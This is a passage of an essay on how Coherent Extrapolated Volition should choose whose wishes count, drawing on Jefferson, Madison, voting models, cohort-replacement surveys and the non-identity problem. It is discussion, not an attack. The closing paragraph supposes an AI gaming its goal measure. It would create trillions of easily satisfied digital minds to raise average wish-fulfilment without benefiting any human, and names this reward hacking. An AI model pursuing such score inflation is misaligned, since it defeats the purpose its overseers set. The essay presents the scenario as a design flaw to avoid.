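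Reflection can solve the problem in some cases. If one of the three opponents would change their mind after learning more, the five admit the outsiders by three to two and the eight admit them by six to two. If nobody would change their mind, the programmers' choice of first members determines whether the outsiders are admitted. Yudkowsky thinks that, more generally, different reasonable starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind as long as the future is a good place to live. That is harder to accept for someone who is included under one starting point but not another.

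Arrhenius thinks Whelan conflates two ways of understanding democracy. Someone who values democracy only as a practical method can draw the boundary wherever it best serves the goal that justified the method. But democracy can also be understood as an ideal, which includes its own principle for drawing the boundary. This is the all-affected principle, that the people relevantly affected by a decision should have some influence over it.

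Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test nuclear weapons. It could test over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it to Mexico. American voters choose the border. They have done nothing undemocratic if territory determines who may vote, but under the all-affected principle, Mexicans should have had a say.

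Whelan and Dahl object that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that this is impossible in practice, but replies that we can still judge which workable arrangement comes closest to the ideal. An AI powerful enough to extrapolate billions of minds might come much closer than any government, because it could estimate whom each decision affects and weight those people accordingly.

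Applied to CEV, the principle would give chimpanzees some influence over the vote on their own citizenship, since few decisions could affect them more. It would also raise the question of whether to count people who will exist only if the decision goes one way. If the programmers write the principle in, they do what Yudkowsky refuses to do with rights, but if they leave it to the members, the members may reject it. The AI would also need to know which effects are relevant, which Arrhenius thinks depends on a view of what people's interests are. The principle gives us grounds to criticise a delegated base, but it doesn't provide a neutral vote to correct one.

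### Voters who choose future voters

Economists have studied what rational members do when they know that the people they admit will vote later. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a society that lasts a known number of periods. At the start of each period, members can admit people from a fixed list of candidates. One vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, each member regards every other person as a friend or an enemy, and everyone knows who likes whom. A member gains one point for each period spent with a friend and loses very slightly more than one for each period spent with an enemy.

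With only one period, the members can simply admit their friends. With two periods, it may be better to make friends wait, because they will bring in friends of their own. In one example, three founders have one, two and four friends among the candidates. If admitted in the first period, these seven would bring in four people whom all the founders dislike. If every founder waited until the second period to admit their friends, the founders' scores would be −5, −3 and 1, ignoring the tiny extra penalty for enemies and the founders' feelings about each other.

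But the third founder gains slightly by admitting four friends at once, even though they will bring in three enemies. Most of the unwelcome people are now coming anyway, so the second founder has less reason to wait, and then so does the first. They all admit their friends immediately and end with −14, −10 and −2. They could agree to wait and threaten to admit every remaining candidate if anyone defects. But Barberà and colleagues doubt that members would always believe this threat, because carrying it out could undermine the society.

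A founder can even benefit from admitting an enemy. In another example, the society lasts four periods and has one founder, who likes five people and dislikes everyone else. Each of the five has one friend of their own. These second-level friends all like only D, and D likes only E. If the founder admits just the five, they bring in their friends in the second period, knowing that the newcomers will not admit D until the end, because D would then bring in E, whom the newcomers dislike.

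If the founder also admits E at the start, the newcomers have no reason to keep D out. The five dislike D, so they now wait until the last period before admitting anyone. The founder ends with 11 points instead of 4 under the model's scoring. A vote to admit someone therefore does not show that the voter thinks that person belongs.

In that model nobody can lose a place. Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, lets clubs shrink as well as grow. People stand in a fixed order of seniority, so a club of size x always consists of persons 1 to x, and each period the members choose the next size by majority vote. Let u(x,i) be what person i gets from one period of a club of size x. The central assumption is that, for any sizes x > y and any persons i > j,

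u(x,i) − u(y,i) > u(x,j) − u(y,j).

In words, people further down the order gain more from a larger club, or lose less from it, than people above them.

Under this assumption there is always an equilibrium, in which the club moves to the size that the member in the middle of the order would choose, given how later votes will go. The club either grows or shrinks, never both, until it stops, and it can stop at a size that its middle member dislikes.

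In Roberts's example, the middle member would like a slightly smaller club but knows that the smaller club would then vote to shrink again. If the club keeps its present size, this member loses 1 in every period. If it shrinks, the member loses nothing in the first period and 4 in every period after that. The member votes for no change as long as they give each period at least a quarter of the weight of the one before it.

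Roberts considers another case that bears directly on the 80% and the 20%. Suppose that everyone prefers a smaller club provided they stay in it, and that a club of ten is stable. In a club of nineteen, the middle member is the tenth most senior, who would keep their place in a club of ten, so the ten most senior members vote out the other nine. In a club of twenty-one, the middle member is the eleventh most senior. A cut to eleven would keep that member in for one period, but the next vote would cut the club to ten and exclude them. If exclusion is bad enough, the eleventh member votes against the first cut.

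People in Yudkowsky's selfish majority might likewise protect the minority because they fear being expelled next. That fear would not protect the minority if the 80% were so alike that none of them expected to be in a later minority, or if they could bind the next round. Roberts's clubs always decide by majority, but CEV's first round may change the rule, so the 80% could expel the 20% and forbid all further expulsions in the same decision.

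### Refusing people one agrees with

Suppose a base has three members who favour plan X and two who favour plan Y. Two outsiders also favour X, but they would admit anyone who asked. If the X supporters think only about the next round, they let the two in by three votes to two, and X now leads by five to two. Then four more supporters of Y ask to join. The two newcomers and the two Y supporters vote to admit them, the three original X supporters vote against, and the four get in by four votes to three. Y wins the following round by six to five, though nobody has changed their mind about either plan.

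If the original X supporters foresee this, they vote three to two against admitting the first two, although those two agree with them about X. Roberts proves a general result of this kind for clubs whose members care nearly as much about the future as about the present. In such clubs, a size is stable if its middle member prefers no other stable size. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended the analysis to constitutions and ruling coalitions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). They found that an arrangement can last because the alternatives that enough people would prefer are unstable. Here the base of seven is unstable because four of its members will enlarge it, and the three original X supporters would rather stay at five than end up with eleven.

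This weakens the case for delegation. A delegated base is supposed to correct the programmers' mistakes about who belongs, but these members may be convinced that the two outsiders belong and still keep them out. Extrapolation could make such exclusion more common, since people who know more and think faster will see further ahead. It could also make people fairer, and the X supporters might then accept the risk of losing. The models take the members' preferences as given, so they cannot settle this.

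The AI could ignore tactical reasons when it asks who should belong, as Arbital proposes for the contributors' check. The three would then admit the two newcomers, the seven would admit the other four, and Y would win. Someone who thinks all six outsiders had a claim to be counted should accept that result. The X supporters could also offer the two newcomers a say about the plans but not about membership. That would keep X ahead but create second-class members.

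They might prefer to admit the two and require five votes out of seven for any later admission. The four Y supporters would then stay out, as long as four members could not repeal the requirement. But the same rule would keep out a child, a chimpanzee or a digital mind whom four of the seven rightly wanted to admit. Yudkowsky wanted rules of this kind to be easy to rewrite so that people could correct such mistakes. But the easier the rules are to rewrite, the more reason the X supporters have to refuse the first two.

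## Asking whoever is alive at each round

With a rolling base, the AI extrapolates every mind that exists at each round. Nobody votes on who belongs, so the X supporters could not keep the two outsiders out, and Yudkowsky's selfish 80% could not remove the other 20%. A girl born a week after launch counts from the next round on, and people who have died since the last round no longer count. The designers still have to decide beforehand which kinds of mind qualify, because "whoever exists" leaves open whether chimpanzees or digital minds count.

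### The earth belongs to the living

The classic argument for counting only the living comes from *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789 that discusses public debt. Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without using it up. Jefferson reasoned that a man has no right to charge his debts to the land after his death, because he could then spend the income of several generations to come. A society has no more rights than its members, he thought, so it cannot do this either.

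To work out how long a society may bind itself, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he let a commitment last until most of the adults alive when it began have died.

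Jefferson calculated the length of that term from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages of 23,994 people at death. A society with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths would have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

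This suggests a limit on how long an AI that repeats its extrapolation should wait between rounds. If the base includes children, the limit from Buffon's table is 24 years and 8 months, by which time half of the people of all ages alive at the start would be dead. The limit could be longer now that people live longer. It would have to be shorter in a growing population, where newcomers can outnumber the original members before many of the original members have died. Among digital minds, it might be a matter of days.

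Jefferson considered the objection that later generations are free as long as they can repeal old laws. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal. An AI that reads everyone's extrapolated wishes would remove most of those obstacles, so an old result could reasonably stay in force until the living would want to change it, provided the base is rolling. A fixed base gives people born after launch no power of repeal.

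Jefferson's principle is also a problem for the rolling base, since a permanent rule that everyone alive must count is a perpetual law. Letting later generations change the rule would allow them to expel people, making the base a delegated one, while forbidding changes would bind them to the designers' choice. Forbidding changes looks easier to defend, because a majority that expels a minority takes away the say that Jefferson thought every living generation should have.

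### Debts, promises and tacit consent

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison replied that the living have a title to the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and whoever benefits from the improvements owes something in return. Some debts also benefit the unborn, such as those taken on to repel a conquest whose evils would have lasted for generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay them. Madison thought obligations could pass from one generation to the next as long as the living did not owe more than they had received.

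A similar problem would arise with bargains that span rounds. Suppose a small community accepts limits on its own growth at the first round in return for a guarantee that its valley will remain undisturbed for 200 years. After sixty years, most of the people on both sides are dead, and the new majority still benefits from the limits but wants to build in the valley. On Jefferson's view the guarantee has lapsed, but on Madison's the majority cannot keep the benefit and drop the obligation. If the community expects Jefferson's view to prevail, it may never accept the limits.

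A rolling base is compatible with either view. It determines whose wishes the AI extrapolates, but the AI could still honour old bargains that benefit the living. The dead may also have claims of their own. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allotment, since carrying out dead people's wishes arguably benefits them. The AI could set those resources aside without counting the dead in any round.

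Madison also had practical objections. A constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age and would encourage factions. If property laws expired on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and people would have less reason to work steadily. An AI that ran a round every week and immediately acted on each result would create the same uncertainty about everything it decided.

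Madison's own solution was tacit consent, meaning that if nobody objects to an established law, we may infer that people accept it. He argued that majority rule also depends on tacit consent, because the rule that a majority may bind everyone first needs unanimous agreement, and people born later never gave theirs. Without tacit consent, a society would have to unanimously re-enact every law whenever it gained a member, or get each newcomer's express agreement to majority rule.

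An AI would be in a better position than Madison's legislators because it extrapolates every newcomer anyway. It could find out whether each of them would accept the rule on reflection, instead of presuming that they would. But someone would still have to decide what to do about those who would refuse.

### A veto over the future

Yudkowsky used the example of Americans in 1800 to raise the related question of whether the past should have "a veto over the future". He was certain that even a very good future would horrify us in some way, because he expected morality to keep improving. Even the characters in 1950s films seemed stranger to him than most of the aliens in films of his own time.

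If it is risky to let a single Last Judge veto the future once, it is riskier to let people who grew up before launch decide every later round. But Yudkowsky thought at least some of the key decisions were rightfully ours, though future generations could rethink them. He also expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their actual decisions to match what they would want on reflection. He does not say who would vote, but it would be strange to limit the vote to people born before launch.

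This argument's weakness is that later values may be worse. The Americans of 1800 were wrong to be horrified by interracial marriage, but people who are horrified by the future will sometimes be right. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, if nobody regulates evolutionary dynamics, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing electorates. A rolling base would follow such a change as readily as it followed moral progress.

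Jefferson's argument avoids this weakness. He claimed that the living are masters of their own persons and may govern themselves as they please, without claiming that the next generation would be wiser. That is a better reason for a rolling base than an expectation of progress, but it won't reassure anyone who fears what the next generation will want.

### How turnover alone changes a result

Suppose the base is 100 people with equal weights. Eighty of them will live to see the next round, and 36 of those (45%) support some measure. The other 20 will die before then, and four of them (20%) support it. Total support is 40%, so the measure fails.

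Twenty newcomers, fifteen of whom support the measure, then replace the dead. Support rises to 51 out of 100 and the measure passes, though nobody has changed their mind.

More generally, let d be the share of the base that dies and is replaced, l the support among those who leave, n the support among the newcomers, and a the support among those who stay. Support is (1 − d)a + dl before the turnover and (1 − d)a + dn after it. The difference is

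d(n − l),

which here is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The views of the people who stay affect whether the measure passes, but they have no effect on the size of the swing.

With the same people, the three kinds of base give different results. Support is 40% in a snapshot taken at launch, and 36 out of 80, or 45%, on a list that drops people when they die. The measure passes only with the rolling base. If forty newcomers with the same views had arrived instead of twenty, support would have reached 66 out of 120, or 55%.

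To produce the same 11 points by persuasion, support among the eighty who stay would have to rise from 45% to 58.75%. Persuasion can also hide turnover. If support among the eighty fell to 31.25% while the newcomers arrived, the total would still be 40%, and anyone who looked only at the totals would think that nothing had happened. If a′ is the support among the stayers at the later round, the full change is

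(1 − d)(a′ − a) + d(n − l).

The first term is the part due to people changing their minds and the second is the part due to turnover.

### Replacement or persuasion

Social scientists have long tried to work out how large each part is. The demographer Norman Ryder argued in 1965 that much social change comes from new cohorts, groups of people born at about the same time, replacing older ones. Ryder called this replacement of people by births and deaths "demographic metabolism", as Striessnig and Lutz explain in *Demographic Metabolism at Work*. On his theory, people form their views early and mostly keep them, so public opinion changes as younger people replace older ones.

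Researchers can estimate both terms of the formula from surveys that ask a new sample the same questions every year or two. For example, Americans moved away from traditional views of gender roles between 1972 and 1988, and both turnover and individual change contributed substantially. Turnover steadily moved views in the same direction, while the effect of individual change varied erratically from one survey to the next.

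Cohort replacement and period effects, which influence people of all ages at once, can also work against each other. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends among U.S. Householders*, compared 43 attitudes in 1972–1976 with the same attitudes in 2006–2008. Most had become more liberal. Cohort replacement and rising education pushed in that direction, but period effects were mildly conservative.

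Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, show more directly who changes their mind. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The data cover three groups of people, each interviewed three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

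Their method relies on the order of the answers. If someone has a settled view and only wavers around it, their answer from four years ago predicts today's answer as well as their answer from two years ago does. If they have changed their mind for good, the more recent answer is the better guide. With y₁, y₂ and y₃ as the three answers, the equation is

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the share of the weight on the more recent earlier answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, while a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change.

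One of the questions was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had merely wavered or misreported, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, fewer than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

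That result was typical. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items. For most items, they estimated that under 1% of the sample had changed their minds for good, and the estimate never exceeded 5%. Gay rights were an exception, with signs of lasting change on all six questions, at a time when President Obama and other leading politicians were coming out in favour of gay marriage. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under seemed to be changing their minds for good.

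Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items with a different statistical method, treating each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted best in 71% of them and lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. For 69 items, the results favoured settled views in all three panels. They consistently favoured lasting change for only three items, all about behaviour: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar.

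These results seem to favour Ryder, but as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, φ in the 2020 method does not register movement when everyone shifts in the same direction at once, because the constant α absorbs it. This matters for their conclusion that cohort replacement was the main cause of changing views on marijuana. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, report that support for legalisation rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years.

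Turnover cannot explain a rise that fast. Even if a fifth of all adults had been replaced in that time, d(n − l) could reach 25 points only if newcomers were 125 points more favourable than the people they replaced, and the largest possible gap is 100. Many adults must have changed their minds. Keskintürk and colleagues also show that we cannot tell from the panel data how, because the same answers could come from many people shifting slightly or from a few reversing their position.

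Longer panel studies find more individual change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Kratz (2025) used German panel data on concern about immigration to show that attitudes can polarise as people age and also from one cohort to the next, and that the second process can hide the first.

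The balance also depends on the topic. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 survey items in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They compared a model that predicts opinions from year of birth alone with one that also lets each cohort change over time. The second model improved on the first by less for topics people find hard to discuss, so cohort replacement seems to matter more for those topics. If that holds generally, cohort replacement would have the most influence on some of the moral questions that people would most want an AI to get right.

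Abortion does not fit the pattern easily. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, published in March 2026, reports minimal differences between American generations and larger ones between survey years. It describes a conservative shift in the 1980s, a more liberal period in the 1990s, another conservative shift around 2000 and a gradual liberal shift since then. PsyPost's *The gender gap in politics is not widening as much* describes similar findings across a range of political issues, where events in particular years mattered more than year of birth.

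The evidence therefore doesn't show a fixed ratio between replacement and persuasion. Replacement changes views slowly and steadily on many questions, while persuasion can change them much faster when an issue becomes prominent. A rolling base would reflect both kinds of change, but a fixed base would exclude change due to replacement.

All of these figures describe what people tell interviewers, and there are no surveys of extrapolated volition.

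### Whether extrapolation would cancel turnover

The size of the swing depends on the gap between the extrapolated wishes of those who leave and those who arrive. If people from different generations would all reach the same conclusions, n equals l, turnover makes no difference, and the choice between a fixed and a rolling base would hardly matter. If extrapolation shrank the gap in the earlier example from 55 points to 10, turnover would shift support by two points instead of 11, which could still decide a close question.

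Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people to converge. Many disagreements come from different guesses about facts, from poor reasoning, or from impulses people wish they did not have, and extrapolation should reduce all three. He also says that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

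But he also expects extrapolation to push some answers further apart. Someone may be unsure what kind of person to become, and hundreds or millions of later decisions may depend on the answer, so two people who seem alike today could end up wanting very different things. Even generations that give the same answers now might diverge under extrapolation if they give them for different reasons.

Surveys offer only weak evidence here. Many views are settled by age 18, which suggests that ordinary adult experience rarely undoes the effects of upbringing. Extrapolation would give people much more than ordinary experience does, though, such as all the relevant facts and a thousand years to think about them. The change in views on gay rights looks more like convergence, but Kiley and Vaisey connect it with the changing positions of political leaders, who could also have moved people the other way.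 CEV would include some influences of this kind, because it extrapolates people as though they had grown up together.

If upbringing does fix where people end up, one generation can still bind the next by controlling how it grows up. Yudkowsky imagines humanity defining a range of acceptable starting points and requiring every mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, might have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to be next. Such a rule could protect children from being extrapolated in bizarre directions, but it would also let the people who defined the range influence every later round. Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws would not prevent this.

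Design could have a stronger effect than upbringing. If a company builds a digital mind with a goal that reflection will never change, the mind will still have that goal after the AI extrapolates its values. The makers of such minds choose n, which is why deliberately creating supporters is much more dangerous than ordinary births.

At each round, the AI could extrapolate the people who were in the base at the previous round, and then everyone alive now, so designers would not have to guess how much turnover matters. If the two results agree, the newcomers have not changed the outcome. If they disagree, the designers still have to decide which result the AI should act on, but they could see the disagreement before the AI acts.

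### Moving between communities

Migration matters to a rolling base only if a city, a country or a settlement in space has its own AI and its own base.

Suppose two communities have 100 people each. In the north 48 people support a measure and in the south 60 do, so it fails in the north and passes in the south. Ten supporters then move north. The measure now has 58 supporters out of 110 in the north and 50 out of 90 in the south, so it passes in both. A single base covering both communities would have had 108 supporters out of 200 before and after the move.

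Madison's idea of tacit consent fits some migrants better than it fits people born into a society. An adult who learned the rules before moving, and who could have stayed at home, has done something that looks like accepting those rules, while a refugee with nowhere else to go has not. The case for counting either of them is the same as for anyone else who has to live under the result.

But a community that counts all its residents can still decide who becomes a resident. If it controls its borders, its current residents can keep out anyone whose views they dislike or whose later votes they fear, which brings back the problems of a delegated base. If it has to admit everyone, a large enough group of outsiders can move in and take over.

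Digital minds could move between communities much faster than humans. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive being transferred from one computer to another, so a group of digital minds might enter a community an hour before a round, change the result and leave an hour later. Communities could guard against this by counting people only where they have lived since the previous round, so that nobody could count in two places at once. But people who moved in to stay would then have to live under one result in which they had no say.

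### People who change their own minds

Someone who clearly remains the same person after enhancement may still want quite different things. A rolling base gives that person the same place as before, but the AI now reads their new mind.

Often this is what the person wanted. Bostrom and Shulman mention people who might use such changes to break an addiction or keep their promises. In a similar case from Yudkowsky, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified by his wish to kill Steve once the hatred had faded, Yudkowsky would not count that wish as part of Fred's volition. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat such regret much like Fred's regret at picking the wrong box.

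The test of later regret fails when a change removes the ability to regret it. Bostrom and Shulman describe people who adopt new motives without foreseeing the drawbacks and then refuse to change back, because the new motives make them want to stay as they are. Employers, religious authorities or political movements might press people to become extremely loyal, and governments might force them to. Afterwards those people would sincerely say they were glad of the change, and an AI that read only their present minds would have no reason to doubt them.

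Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one safeguard, letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind judge a modification to that mind.

1. The person saves a copy of their mind before the change.
2. They make the change and live with it for a while.
3. The saved mind is started again and sees what the modified person has become.
4. It approves the change or vetoes it.

The saved mind knows the effects of the change but has not undergone it, so it can object to a new motive that the modified person would defend.

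This lets a person's earlier self veto later changes, and Yudkowsky's worry about the Americans of 1800 applies here too. A person at 20 might be wrongly appalled by the calm, religious or unambitious person they would become by 40. It also matters which saved state does the judging. If each one judges only the next change, a long series of small steps could end somewhere the first would never have accepted. If the first judges every change, the person can never outgrow the opinions they had when they saved it.

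A veto must also have some consequence. Restoring the saved mind would erase everything the modified person has experienced since the change, possibly against their will. A milder consequence would be to let them live as they are but extrapolate their earlier values, v(i,t−1), in the next round. The AI could do this even for biological humans, who cannot save their minds, if it kept its model of each person from the previous round.

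That would add a partial snapshot to a rolling base, and the designers would have to limit it to deliberate modifications so that it did not also block ordinary learning. It is hard to draw a line between the two. Bostrom and Shulman expect that powerful AIs might persuade humans very easily, and a person talked into a new loyalty by such an AI may have changed as much as one who edited that loyalty into their own mind.

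Saved states cannot protect newcomers, because a child or a newly built digital mind has no earlier self to consult about the values it starts with. Other people therefore choose its upbringing or design without that check.

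## Counting people whose existence depends on the result

With a rolling base, the AI's decisions help determine whose values it extrapolates next. A policy on housing, schooling or computing power affects who has children and when, which digital minds companies build, and what these newcomers come to want. In the next round, their extrapolated wishes shape a new policy, which in turn shapes the people after them.

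Governments affect later voters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that the present generation can influence future people by changing their desires and circumstances, while remote future people cannot affect the well-being of anyone alive now. An AI that acts on extrapolated wishes could influence future people much more than any government could, and could foresee more of the effects.

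The problem is harder because CEV is supposed to look ahead for outcomes that people will regret, and the AI's own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. Yudkowsky was still working out how to order the calculation so that it would not become an infinite recursion. If the AI's choice also determines who will be alive to regret it, the AI can't identify the people whose regret should guide the choice until it has chosen.

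### Two policies and the people they produce

Suppose 100 people must choose between P, housing everyone in large cities, and Q, housing everyone in small towns. The AI does what the extrapolated majority wants, and by the next round a new generation has replaced the whole population.

Suppose also that most people come to want what they did not grow up with. P produces a population in which 60% favor Q, and Q produces one in which 60% favor P. If the first result is P, the next is Q, and the results alternate forever.

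Yudkowsky calls this pattern "muddle" when it occurs in one person, such as someone who would not want a banana tomorrow if they got one but would complain if they didn't get one. CEV gives muddled wishes less force. That doesn't help here, because the contradiction is between the people of the cities and the people of the towns, who never meet and may all have clear, settled wishes.

Slower turnover does not stop the alternation either. If only a fifth of the population is new at each round, the result still eventually changes every round, with majorities of about 51% instead of 60%. If changing the policy required 55% support, each policy would last about five rounds. Requiring more than 60% would end the alternation, but only by making the existing policy permanent.

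Compromise works better when a policy can be divided. Suppose the AI houses people in towns in proportion to the number who want towns. If everyone starts in cities, the share living in towns goes to 60%, then 48%, then 50.4%, and settles at 50%. But some decisions can't be divided, such as whether to allow a certain kind of digital mind at all.

Suppose instead that most people prefer what they grew up with, so P produces a population in which 60% favour P, and Q produces one in which 60% favour Q. Whichever policy comes first then lasts for ever.

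Suppose there are two policies, and let f(x) be the policy that the people produced by policy x would choose. Policy x is stable if f(x) = x. Both policies are stable if people always choose the policy that produced them, and neither is stable if they always choose the other one.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar difficulty about wisdom. Asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser is circular, because the question already requires a definition. We can instead ask what definition you would choose if you knew more, then ask the resulting wiser self, and repeat until the answer stops changing. With P and Q, this procedure either never settles or settles on whatever policy came first.

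He says that if the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, suspend itself or shut down safely instead of guessing. If there are several stable endpoints, he says it might extrapolate what thoughtful people would think of the whole range, to see whether one is obviously best. That could rule out a terrible but stable endpoint. It helps less with cities and towns, because the AI still has to decide whose opinions to extrapolate, and people from each background may prefer their own.

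### What later approval is worth

If the AI chooses P and most people prefer what they grew up with, 60% of the next generation will approve. The same share would have approved of Q if the AI had chosen that instead. Approval is evidence for a policy only if it is more likely when the policy is good than when it is bad, so approval that would be equally common either way is not evidence that P was the right choice.

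When people grow up under a policy, their disapproval of it is more informative than their approval. If they reject it even though it could have shaped their tastes since childhood, something has probably gone wrong. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from people whose existence and upbringing didn't depend on the policy, such as those who lived as adults both with and without the policy. Later approval from digital minds is especially weak evidence, because a builder who wants their approval can design them to give it.

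### Counting later minds in advance

The AI could instead count later people before it acts. The best reason to do so is that some decisions are irreversible. If the first round uses up a resource or settles which kinds of mind may ever exist, people who would have objected can't undo that by being counted in the second round. Counting later people in advance would also give them some influence over the present, which they otherwise lack.

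But the AI has to know whom to count. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone affected by a decision, becomes circular here. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the argument with two options, one affecting only A and the other only B. If only those actually affected may vote, A should decide if the first option wins and B if the second does, so we cannot tell who may vote until the vote is over.

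Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any available option might affect. An hour or a dollar spent on one thing could be spent on almost anything else, so he concluded that in principle virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower principle against this argument. Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's version is the only coherent one but is useless for drawing boundaries, because it excludes virtually no one.

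Goodin did not think including too many people was harmful, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones, and objects that the million may vote from prejudice or from preferences about how others live. Even random votes would not cancel exactly. If the thousand split 600 to 400, a million random votes would reverse their decision about 42% of the time. An AI that could recognise indifference would avoid the problem of random votes, but not that of prejudice.

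Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, answers the circularity more directly. He considers a version of the objection from David Miller, in which one policy gives group X 10 units of benefit and takes 10 from group Y, while another gives X 5 and leaves Y as it was. Miller would say that only the first policy affects Y, so whether Y should have a say depends on the outcome. Arrhenius replies that Y has 10 units at stake and X has 5, whichever policy is chosen, so we can tell beforehand that both groups should take part. If we are unsure whether a person has anything at stake, we can adjust their influence to match the probability that they do.

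Arrhenius also considers a possible infinite regress. If your vote affects me, perhaps I should have a vote on how you vote, and others should have a vote on that. He answers that each further vote has the same stakes for the same people, so it only repeats the original choice. That is true when the people stay the same, but the regress between P and Q is harder to dismiss because each result brings in different people.

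Miller's groups also exist under both policies. If the members of Y would exist under only one policy, we cannot work out their stake without comparing their lives with never having existed.

### People who owe their existence to the decision

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem shows how common such cases are. In 1984 he imagined a choice between two economic policies, one of which would slightly raise living standards over the next century. The choice would affect whom people married and when they conceived their children. A child conceived at a different time would be a different person. Parfit thought that after three centuries there might be nobody in the community who would have been born under both policies.

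In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö concludes that political decisions do not, in the ordinary sense, affect people who live several generations later. If we had decided differently, other people would have lived instead of them, so they would not have been better or worse off. The all-affected principle therefore gives us no reason to include them.

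One objection Tännsjö has met is that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will surely have a common interest in our disposing of nuclear waste safely. Tännsjö replies that if we dispose of it badly, the people who result will be glad we did, as long as their lives are worth living, because they would not have existed if we had disposed of it safely. Tännsjö agrees that careless disposal is wrong, but thinks we have to explain why without saying that it wrongs anyone in particular.

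Tännsjö's argument is weaker against a rolling base than against counting people in advance. The girl born a week after launch was conceived before it, so the AI's first decision can make her better or worse off. A child conceived two years later may exist only because of that decision. But once she is alive, every later decision can help or harm her, so the argument is no reason to leave her out of later rounds.

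Digital minds also complicate the argument because a company could run exactly the same program under either of two economic policies, whereas nobody can arrange for the same child to be conceived under both. If the program counts as the same mind in both cases, one policy can be better for it than the other even before anyone has run it.

Tännsjö also considers what would happen if we gave future people representatives anyway. Suppose policy A leads to ten billion very happy people, and policy B to eleven billion other people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy we choose, the representatives of the people who then exist report that their constituents approve. This is the P and Q problem again, except that most of us would say one of these policies is clearly better.

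If both groups have representatives before the decision, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion and B wins. We could avoid this by giving people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain from existing. If a very happy life counts for 80 and a life barely worth living for 1, A wins by 800 billion to 11 billion. But a policy that produced 900 billion people with lives barely worth living would then beat A.

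Tännsjö points out that such a system would follow total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Under this view, an enormous population with barely tolerable lives can be better than a smaller, happier one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts that conclusion but thinks this kind of representation is too fanciful, and would rather have the present generation try to find the morally correct answer. In CEV, that would mean extrapolating what existing people think we owe to future people, rather than working out how future people would vote.

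### Sentientist CEV

Moret does not want the interests of future minds to depend on whether existing humans care about them. Sentientist CEV aims to fulfill what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree that they want if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. Although the definition mentions future beings, they have no influence until they exist, so Sentientist CEV uses a very broad rolling base. After each action, the AI adds any new sentient beings, including digital minds, and extrapolates everyone again before it chooses the next action.

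Moret rejects the more obvious way of including future beings, which is to fulfil the wishes of everyone the AI expects to exist after it acts. The AI could then score well on this goal by creating huge numbers of digital minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy. Suppose it fulfils the wishes of eight billion humans only 50% on average. If it creates eight trillion minds that want only to count to ten, and lets them, average fulfilment rises to 99.95% although no human is better off. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for.

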